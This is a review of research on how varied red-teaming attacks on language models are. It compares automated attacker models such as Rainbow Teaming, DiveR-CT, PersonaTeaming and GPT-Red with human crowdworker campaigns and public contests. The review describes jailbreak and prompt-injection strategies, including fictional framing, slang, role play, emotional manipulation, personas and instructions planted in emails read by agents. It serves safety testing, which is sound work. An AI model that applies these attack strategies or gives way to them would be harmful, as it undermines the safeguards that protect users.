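In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Chris Tava trained an attacker and its target against each other to see whether the attacks would become less varied, as Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported earlier in 2026. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B and the target was Phi-4-mini. In each round, the attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 requests from AdvBench, then trained on which ones had succeeded. It did this twice, and then the target trained to refuse the successful attacks and keep answering harmless requests. Each of the three runs lasted 12 rounds.

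Tava tested the attacker on 26 other AdvBench requests, with eight prompts for each, against the original version of the target. The measure of variety, which Tava calls Attack Diversity Retention, compares within-seed spread before and after training:

diversity retained = sum over requests of spread after training ÷ sum over requests of spread before training.

A value of 1 means training left the spread unchanged. Here are the results after round 12, with 95% intervals in brackets. The last two columns come from the final training update.

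| Run | Success on first try | Diversity retained | Diversity retained, similar lengths | Growth in prompt length | Most common strategy's share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% → 85% | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.71 (0.61–0.84) | 1.89 times | 79% |
| 2 | 0% → 58% | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 0.68 (0.54–0.75) | 1.16 times | 63% |
| 3 | 0% → 77% | 0.63 (0.57–0.70) | 0.72 (0.65–0.80) | 2.07 times | 32% |

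Attack success rose by 58 to 81 points while the prompts lost nearly two fifths of their spread. The loss came late in training: none of the runs met Tava's criterion for a clear reduction at round 4 or round 8, and in two runs the prompts first became more varied, with the ratio reaching 1.41 and 1.66. Measuring an attacker's diversity only at the start of training could easily miss the loss.

Length explains part of the fall. Even before training, pairs of long prompts had more similar embeddings than pairs of short ones, and the prompts grew longer during training. Tava sorted pairs of prompts into three bands by length and compared spread within each band. This reduced the loss to between 28% and 32%. All three intervals now extend above 0.75, the threshold Tava had set in advance, but they stay below 1, so some narrowing remains. The correction is incomplete because the longest band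 has no upper limit and contained nearly all the trained prompts in runs 1 and 3. Run 2 is better evidence that length isn't the main cause, because its prompts grew least and lost the most variety.

The three ratios are nearly identical, but the runs ended with different mixes of strategies. In run 1, 79% of successful attacks presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical. In run 3, four strategies each accounted for between 17% and 32% of the successes. Within-seed spread hardly distinguishes an attacker that relies on one strategy from one that uses four, so testers should report the mix of strategies too. Tava's strategy labels are rough because they come from the nearest of seven descriptions in an embedding space and no person checked them.

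Three runs are few, and they all used the same 26 test requests. Tava also chose when to stop, partly because of the budget, after seeing that all three intervals lay below the threshold. Stopping at a low point makes the final ratios look too low. However, the ratio typically moved by only 0.04 to 0.06 between updates, so the timing can't explain a fall of nearly 0.4. A bigger limitation is that the experiment had no second attacker with a different reward, so it can't show whether the reward, the co-training or some other setting caused the narrowing.

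### Rewarding prompts for being new

Hong and colleagues compared rewards for attacker models. Their "curiosity-driven" attacker earned a bonus for prompts that shared few words with its earlier prompts and for prompts whose embeddings were far from the earlier ones. The bonus shrank as the attacker repeated a prompt. Against two models trained to follow instructions, this attacker wrote more varied prompts and drew more toxic answers than one rewarded only for success.

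The paper also reports 196 prompts that drew toxic answers from Llama 2 7B, a model with heavy safety training. That result is doubtful, because all four examples printed in the body of the paper are muddled refusals with nothing toxic in them. One says that college football is not a real activity. Another says that the user is a language model and so can't become a doctor, and the classifier gave this answer a 94% chance of being toxic. An attacker model with a bonus for novelty will keep finding odd prompts, and some of these will succeed only because they confuse the classifier.

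DiveR-CT, from Zhao and colleagues, sets a threshold for attack success. A tester gains little from an answer that scores 0.96 for harm instead of 0.83, so once the attacker's average score is high enough, it can increase its reward only by varying the prompts. The table compares attackers trained against a small GPT-2 chatbot, with higher numbers meaning more variety.

| Attacker | Attack success rate (%) | Diversity from Self-BLEU | Mean embedding distance |
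|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for success only | 88.5 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Curiosity-driven | 86.8 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, high threshold | 86.9 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| DiveR-CT, medium threshold | 68.6 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| DiveR-CT, low threshold | 48.5 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

Rewarding success alone produced almost no variety, and adding a novelty bonus restored a lot of it at nearly the same success rate. This is good evidence that the reward causes much of the narrowing. Lowering the threshold has diminishing returns, since giving up the first 18 points of success clearly increased word diversity, but giving up the next 20 added almost nothing.

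The scores are similar to the rewards, though, so they are poor evidence of anything else. One version of DiveR-CT based its novelty bonus on a prompt's average distance from all earlier prompts, not just the most similar ones. It had a higher mean distance than the standard version (0.41 compared with 0.39) but did worse on the other three diversity scores. None of the rewards or scores explicitly measures style. Zhao and colleagues noticed that their attacker model often generated requests for humour, satire or sarcasm, which suggests some variety in tone, but they didn't count these requests.

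### Rainbow Teaming

A style grid gives an attacker specific gaps to fill. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, built an attack program around a grid of ten kinds of harm and ten attack styles, such as slang, misspellings, role play and emotional manipulation. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt, and the full grid is called the archive. The program repeats five steps:

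1. It picks a prompt at random from the archive and chooses a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell, first for the harm and then for the style.
3. The program discards the rewrite if its wording is too close to the original's, which happens about 24% of the time.
4. The target model answers the new prompt.
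5. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell. The prompt with the more harmful answer keeps the place.

After 2,000 repetitions, about 92% of the prompts in the archive drew unsafe answers from Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, and 98% from Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 judged the answers, and its judgments matched people's 81% of the time on a sample of 100, about as often as people agreed with each other. A version that wrote every prompt from scratch instead of adapting old ones did worse, because a prompt that works for one crime often needs only small changes to work for another.

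The program assigns each prompt's cell before writing the prompt, and no classifier checks the result. Samvelyan and colleagues reasonably argue that classifiers make mistakes and that a model left to choose its own styles might ignore some of them. But without a check, a filled slang cell proves only that the program requested slang. The judge evaluates only the answers, so a plain hypothetical question can replace a real slang prompt in the slang cell if it draws a worse answer. The harm axis is more reliable because one of the two success measures counts an attack only if the answer matches the cell's harm.

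A full grid can still contain many similar prompts. In an experiment without the third step, the filter, attack success rose from 92% to 99%, but the archive's Self-BLEU rose from 0.42 to 0.79 because the program reused its best prompts in many cells. Cell coverage would be identical for both archives, since each had prompts in all 100 cells. Even with the filter, two rewrites of the same original can be nearly alike, because the program compares a prompt only with the one it came from.

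Fixed suites made this way also overfit to the model they evolved against. Archives evolved against Mistral 7B succeeded on 96% of prompts against Mistral and on 1% against Llama 2 7B. Archives evolved against Llama 3 8B transferred much better, with 82% success against Mistral and 66% against GPT-4o. Makers who want one suite for many models should therefore evolve it against a well-defended model, or against several models.

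A model can also learn to resist a suite without becoming nearly as safe as its score suggests. Samvelyan and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on prompts from 12 archives and tested it on three others. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, but when they ran the whole search again on the trained model, the rate reached 39%.

### Checking which cells are full

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, label prompts after the attacker has written them. Their grid has 14 harms and 11 styles, or 154 cells. A safety classifier identifies the harm from the target's answer, and GPT-4.1 picks the style. Under these labels, their rerun of Rainbow Teaming filled only 40% of the cells against Llama 3.1 8B, 46% against Qwen2.5-7B and 66% against Gemma 2 9B.

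That figure is much lower than a full archive would suggest. Missing styles may explain the gap, but a prompt can also land outside its intended cell because the target's answer involves a different harm, or because the prompt mixes two styles and GPT-4.1 labels it as the other one. As with AutoPI's injections, the program can aim at a cell chosen in advance, but the coverage count should come from labels on the finished prompts.

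Under the same labels, older suites covered little of the grid. Prompts from AdvBench and another safety dataset together filled just 11% to 13% of it. For comparison, a suite that covered every harm in only one style would fill 9%.

Wang and colleagues' method trains four attacker models and assigns each some of the styles. An attacker's reward is the product of three estimates: how harmful the answer is, how likely the answer is to involve the requested harm, and how likely the prompt is to have the requested style. Every few hundred steps, the method reassigns each style, roughly to whichever attacker produces it most. The four attackers together filled 96% to 98% of the cells. Specialisation may not be the main reason for this coverage, since in a test on Gemma, two attackers filled 96% and eight filled 98%. Training a model on examples labelled with their harm and style raised coverage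 by 9 to 15 points before any reinforcement learning.

GPT-4.1's labels were part of both the training reward and the score, so the attackers might have learned to get the right labels from GPT-4.1 without writing in the requested styles. To test this, Wang and colleagues relabelled the prompts with an open model that wasn't used in training. The attackers' total score, which adds up the harmfulness of the best prompt in each cell, fell by 2% to 10%. The score of the runner-up, which had never trained on style labels, fell by 4% to 11%. If the attackers had been exploiting GPT-4.1's quirks, their score should have fallen much more than the runner-up's. This is reassuring, but two language models can mislabel slang in the same way, and no person labelled any of the prompts.

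Even if the 98% figure is accurate, it applies to a narrow list of categories. Emotional manipulation is the only category about tone, and a single category covers all uncommon dialects. The attackers are also instructed to write one-line questions, so the suite has no long, rambling messages.

### Writing in character

A persona is a short description of an invented person, and it can change vocabulary, tone and claimed identity at once. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) added personas to RainbowPlus, a successor to Rainbow Teaming. Some were experts at attacking models and others were ordinary users. The researchers wrote four and had GPT-4o generate the rest to suit each seed request. They tested the prompts on six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. They scored diversity as 1 minus Self-BLEU for single words.

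| Persona | Attack success rate (%) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 0.59 |
| Political strategist (expert) | about 21 | 0.55 |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 25.7 | 0.58 |
| Stay-at-home mother (user) | 14.3 | 0.57 |
| Yoga instructor (user) | 13.3 | 0.63 |
| Generated experts | 22.3 | 0.63 |
| Generated users | 16.0 | 0.67 |

Using a single persona throughout a suite makes its prompts more alike, and three of the four fixed personas scored lower than the version without a persona. Generated personas avoid this because they change with each request. Expert personas raised attack success the most. Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive makes attacks stronger, while details of everyday life make them more varied. This is plausible, but the two groups of personas also differ in many other ways.

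A score based on single words can't show whether a new persona adds a new style. The words most typical of successful prompts from the stay-at-home mother persona include "homemade", "1920s" and "prohibition", which reflect subject matter more than how mothers write. Some rewrites also change the request, so a higher success rate may partly reflect easier requests. For example, one seed asked for an argument that women are less intelligent than men, and the version without personas turned it into a question about race.

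Personas could improve fidelity, since real requests come from people with jobs, families and habits of speech. But GPT-4o's text for a yoga instructor is a guess, and nobody compared the results with messages from real yoga instructors. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the personas can be stereotypical. They also built a tool in which people write their own personas, and tried it with 11 professionals who test AI systems. Ten of them wrote at least one persona based on themselves. Participants said the model's rewrites suggested attacks they wouldn't have thought of. They were more reluctant to write extreme prompts when the persona was "I" than when it was an invented character, so a suite built from personas that people base on themselves might be more realistic but also milder.

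### What OpenAI asks of its attacker

OpenAI has trained an attacker on a far larger scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that looks mainly for prompt injections, trained with about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. They list diversity as one of three goals, alongside working on unfamiliar targets and obeying the limits a real attacker would face. They write that a strong attacker "should not collapse to a single style of attack", even when its task stays the same.

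GPT-Red's predecessors failed this requirement. When trained against a single defending model, they often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as Tava's attacker did. To fix this, OpenAI trained against many defenders with different strengths, so that no single attack would work on all of them. Unlike a novelty bonus, this method rewards only differences that affect whether an attack works, so the attacker gains nothing by swapping in synonyms. But if every defender is weak to the same style, the attacker can use that style against all of them and never need another.

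For jailbreaks, OpenAI also rejects attacks that don't resemble a plausible user conversation. This should improve fidelity, but such a filter might well have excluded the adversarial poems.

Wallace and colleagues read the attacks and found that they varied strongly, even within one training environment. They also took attacks that an early version of the attacker had found against each of nine defenders and tried them on the other eight, where many failed. This shows that the attacker adapts to its target, but not how many kinds of attack it can produce, because nine attacks, one for each defender, could produce the same pattern. A count against a published taxonomy, like the technique coverage that Damianakis and Psounis report for AutoPI, would measure that number directly.

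The missing count makes the safety results harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red then succeeded against it less than 4% of the time in a new set of scenarios. On other tests, made up of attacks, datasets and task types held back from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Scoring errors and the deliberate choice of strong attacks explain some of that gap. The low figure also comes from the same attacker that helped train the model, and Rainbow Teaming's results show how much such a test can overstate a model's safety. GPT-Red found more working attacks than human red-teamers did in the same scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues warn that people may still find kinds of attack that it misses.

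## Suites written by people

People can draw on experience that an attacker model lacks. Someone who speaks a dialect knows how it looks in a text message, and someone targeted by a stereotype has heard both polite and crude versions of it. People also invent new attacks. But a campaign collects only its participants' styles, and its rules, pay and time limits narrow the range further. In two large campaigns, about 50 people wrote most of the prompts.

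### What people add

For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had attended South Korean universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans look down on these universities. The participants tried to get chatbots to express stereotypes about people like themselves. They used their experiences of discrimination to devise attack strategies, but the work also caused them stress and negative thoughts about their own group.

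The campaign's design probably affected the wording of the prompts. Participants could consult hint cards that suggested strategies, which may have made their attacks more alike. Kim and colleagues also turned away seven volunteers who showed symptoms of trauma. This was a sensible precaution, but the prompts may therefore lack the words of people the stereotypes had hurt most.

In *STAR*, a Google DeepMind project, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) assigned half the attacks about each demographic group to members of that group and half to outsiders. They found no significant difference in success. Membership mattered more for judging the answers. Members said that 45% of the dialogues broke the rules on hate speech or stereotypes. The paper gives both 30% and 39% as the overall figure for outsiders, but neither fits its separate figures of 41% for hate speech and 41% for stereotypes,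 so the real gap is probably about four points. The study did not measure whether members and outsiders used different styles.

A campaign run in a language other than English can still draw on a narrow group of writers. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes a campaign in which 48 master's students at Sapienza University of Rome, all taking the same course on AI and robotics, attacked a model in two-hour sessions, mostly in Italian.

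Professional red teams can be just as narrow. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China whose work involved red teaming. The interviewees were aged 20 to 35, and only two were women. The interviews revealed little user-centred testing, and some risks to vulnerable users became visible only after release.

### How 324 writers become 77

The best-known crowdworker campaign is Anthropic's, which Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They asked 324 crowdworkers in the United States to "make the AI behave badly" in short conversations, and collected 38,961 attacks. About 50 people wrote about 80% of the attacks, averaging roughly 620 each, while the others averaged 28.

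The effective number of writers is the number of equally prolific people who would give the same concentration:

effective number of writers = 1 ÷ sum over writers of (share of prompts by that writer)².

The sum is the chance that two randomly drawn prompts have the same writer. If 50 people each wrote 1.6% of the attacks and the other 274 split the remaining 20% equally, that chance is 1.3% and the effective number of writers is 77. The real effective number is probably lower, because people within each group won't all have written the same amount.

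Writers have habits, so a count of prompts overstates the range of styles. Let ρ be the correlation between two prompts by the same person in whether they use a particular style. It is 0 if personal habits make no difference, and 1 if each person uses the style either always or never. For estimating how common the style is,

effective number of prompts = number of prompts ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where m is the average, over all prompts, of how many prompts the same person wrote. Here m is about 504. Even a weak habit, with ρ at 0.1, reduces 38,961 prompts to the equivalent of about 760 independent ones. With ρ at 1, they are worth only 77, the same as the effective number of writers.

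Rare styles are the most likely to be underrepresented. If 1% of crowdworkers write in a certain dialect, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 324 does, but only a 40% chance that at least one of the 50 prolific writers does. If the only one is a less active worker who writes 28 attacks, the dialect makes up 0.07% of the collection.

Concentration can also distort the Good-Turing estimate of coverage, which depends on how many styles occur exactly once. If one prolific writer uses a style 600 times and nobody else uses it, the style counts as common. Counting the people who used each style, instead of the prompts, would avoid this.

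Ganguli and colleagues think that paying workers per set of conversations encouraged repetition. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five, so they earned more per hour by working faster. Some reused a fill-in template that asked for insults about one group after another.

Workers given the open-ended instructions also missed some obvious attacks. The collection has no attacks involving computer code, although the models had trained on some code. It also lacks a kind of role-play attack that Anthropic staff had found to work. The demographic survey suggests that few or no workers came from some groups. Of the 115 who answered, 94 were white, one was Hispanic and none was under 25. Ganguli and colleagues collected the attacks anonymously, so they couldn't check whether people from different backgrounds attacked differently.

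### Spreading people's attacks with a grid

Weidinger and colleagues directed people with something like a style grid. For each attack, software filled a template with up to five parameters: the rule to break, how adversarial to be, the use case to imitate, the participant's choice of topic, and sometimes a demographic group to target. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 dialogues this way, averaging 16 turns. They were paid for their time, so they had no financial reason to rush.

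The method spread attacks fairly evenly over the demographic groups, apart from a few for which Weidinger and colleagues couldn't recruit enough people. None of the parameters specifies style, although the required level of adversariality probably affects tone. A campaign could add a parameter for style, but participants told to write in a dialect they don't speak would produce an imitation. Each extra parameter also gives them more to keep in mind.

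Weidinger and colleagues compared their STAR dialogues with dialogues from Anthropic's campaign and a public challenge at the hacker convention DEF CON, and with conversations that real users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. They took up to 4,000 dialogues from each of the four collections, embedded them, reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with a method called UMAP, and divided the resulting map into 20 clusters.

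The last three columns below are calculated from their counts. The effective number of clusters uses the same formula as the effective number of writers. Overlap compares how a collection and the user-flagged dialogues are distributed across the 20 clusters, and is 100% when the two distributions are identical.

| Collection | Largest cluster | Share in largest cluster | Effective number of clusters | Overlap with user-flagged dialogues |
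|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 8.3 | 30% |
| DEF CON | Refusals and AI training | 18% | 10.3 | 45% |
| STAR | Gender and race bias | 25% | 7.4 | 31% |
| User-flagged | Advice and recommendations | 30% | 7.3 | 100% |

Weidinger and colleagues write that the map shows low clustering for STAR, but in a caption in the same paper they describe the clustering as similar to that of the other collections. By these counts, STAR is more concentrated than either of the other red-teaming collections. This concentration was partly deliberate, because the campaign focused on hate speech and stereotypes. The results are therefore good evidence that detailed instructions can steer people towards chosen topics, but not that such instructions broaden coverage.

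A map like this can show a large gap in subject matter. The cluster about images and software contains 426 user-flagged dialogues and only 12 from the three red-teaming collections combined. STAR's participants couldn't upload files, which may explain part of that gap.

The map is much less useful for style. Ordinary embeddings mostly follow topic, so a formal request and a slang version of it would probably be close together. Weidinger and colleagues also embedded whole dialogues, including the chatbots' replies. Refusals form their own clusters, so a difference between chatbots can look like a difference between the people attacking them.

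Blank space on the map isn't a reliable sign of a gap, because UMAP is designed mainly to keep near neighbours together and can distort longer distances. The size of a patch is therefore a poor guide to its variety, and a style missing from all four collections may not leave a hole. Testers who want to compare styles should label only the human messages and count the labels, instead of using the two-dimensional map.

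### What the instructions change

Some instructions rule out styles directly. In a campaign called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, Meta told people to avoid swear words and limited each message to 30 words, so nobody who followed the instructions could submit an abusive rant or a long story. A multilingual exercise in the Asia-Pacific region gave no points to attacks that took too many turns, which discouraged gradual ones.

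Feffer and colleagues discuss both campaigns in their review of 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 involved human red-teamers. They identified 13 ways in which instructions vary, including length, examples, time limits and incentives. In their earlier review, from 2024, they urged organisers to document such choices. They now argue that nobody can interpret a success rate without knowing the instructions used.

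They also ran an experiment on instructions in which models, not people, carried out all the attacks. They started with five sets of instructions from real human campaigns. GLM-4.7-Flash rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, making 45 sets. The same model then wrote 100 attacks for each set and refined them with PAIR, an automated attack method. Five target models received the attacks, for a total of 22,500, of which 20,812 gave usable results.

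| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Harm described broadly / in more detail / with a specific example | 18.3 / 16.1 / 17.3 |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0 / 14.9 / 19.2 |
| Without examples / with examples | 14.4 / 21.7 |
| Without harm definitions / with harm definitions | 18.7 / 15.1 |

Only the kind of harm and the level of detail varied independently of the original instructions. As the instructions became more specific, the success rate for physical harm fell steadily from 14.6% to 12.5%, but for psychological harm it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. The most specific instructions named one example request for each kind of harm, so the rise may be due to the particular example used for psychological harm.

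The other effects are harder to interpret. Only two of the five original sets had examples, so anything else that distinguished those two could explain the higher success rate. The same applies to harm definitions, which also appeared in two sets. Length, which ranged from 73 to 373 words, also varied mainly with the original set. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They found the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with a leading commercial model as the attacker, and again with it as the target, but both repeats used the same five original sets.

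The biggest limitation for style coverage is that the experiment measured success rate rather than variety of style. Examples might raise the success rate by giving the attacker something to copy, which would make the prompts less varied. People may also react to instructions differently from models, since they get bored, skim and bring their own ideas. A campaign could test the effect on people by giving examples to a random half of its participants and counting the styles each half uses.

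### Public competitions

Competitions attract far more people than laboratory studies do. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people took part in a contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI in March and April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute as a sponsor. They made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their own rules, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

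*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest in which 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The top 50 people accounted for about 88% of the activity. By the same calculation as before, the effective number of participants is at most about 64, fewer than in Anthropic's campaign even though more people took part.

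Dziemian and colleagues also come close to measuring the range of style. They used language models to draw up a list of 27 strategies and label every attempt, with four labels per attempt on average. Attackers claimed a legitimate reason for the harmful action in 51% of attempts and claimed urgency in 24%. They used other languages or switched between languages in only 0.6%, and used emotional appeals in 0.4%. The labels are rough, since the paper reports no human check of the labeling.

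Emotional appeals also had the lowest success rate, 1.6%, so participants may have had good reason to avoid them. But there were only 1,152 such attempts, roughly two for each combination of model and scenario, which is too few to show that any particular model resists them. The attempts were also instructions planted in material an agent reads, such as emails, so they show little about what happens when a frightened user makes a harmful request directly.

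Turning a contest into a fixed suite can leave fewer examples of rare styles. Dziemian and colleagues built a suite of 2,679 attacks by sampling up to nine successful ones for each model and scenario. Emotional appeals account for about 18 of the 8,648 successful attacks, so a proportional sample of 2,679 would contain about six.

Many successful attacks were also near-copies of each other. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and scenarios. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the other four groups also had a single author.

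Prizes encourage this kind of reuse. The 2025 contest offered $171,800, partly for the number of successful attacks and for speed, so someone with a working template could earn more by changing a few words and resubmitting it than by looking for a new style. The contest also rewarded the first person to break a model, which encourages people to search, but not necessarily for an unusual way of writing.

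A prize can also favour one style directly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest that paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge. Prompts from that contest are probably terser than what the contestants normally write.

### Comparing people with machines

OpenAI found that GPT-Red produced more working attacks than people did in the same scenarios, but such results are hard to generalise. Even the success rate for people depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in Dziemian and colleagues' contest could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Their success rate was 3.2% per attempt but 12.8% per submission. An automated method that is scored only on its best prompt for each request will look better than people who are scored on every attempt.

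Each conversation in Anthropic's campaign cost about $1.50 to $1.90 in pay. Suppose a crowdworker costs $1.70 per attack and succeeds 10% of the time, while an attacker model costs one cent per attack and succeeds 1% of the time. A budget of $17 buys ten attacks from the crowdworker or 1,700 from the model. If the attacks are independent, the crowdworker has a 65% chance of at least one success and the model is almost certain to have one, but the model's successes might all be in one style.

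Crowdworkers vary so much in skill that the choice of people can decide the result. Ganguli and colleagues estimated how effective each worker was and found that some were far better than others. An attacker model might beat the average crowdworker but lose to the best one, so a fair report would compare it with both.

Human and automated attacks may also be designed for different goals. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, human competitors had to get the model to complete both the user's original task and the attacker's, while automated attacks only had to get it to complete the attacker's. The paper's main results scored both groups only on the attacker's task, but the competitors had designed their prompts to achieve both tasks.

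The judges can differ too. Anthropic's workers rated the success of their own attacks. When other people reviewed a sample of the attacks, agreement on the five-point scale was only 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A comparison of human and automated attacks should use the same judge, targets, goals and budget for both.

Equal numbers of prompts can come from very different numbers of writers, which affects comparisons of their range of styles. A thousand prompts from one attacker model may be more like a thousand from one prolific crowdworker than one each from a thousand people. Testers should therefore report how the number of styles grows as they add writers, counting each attacker model as one writer.
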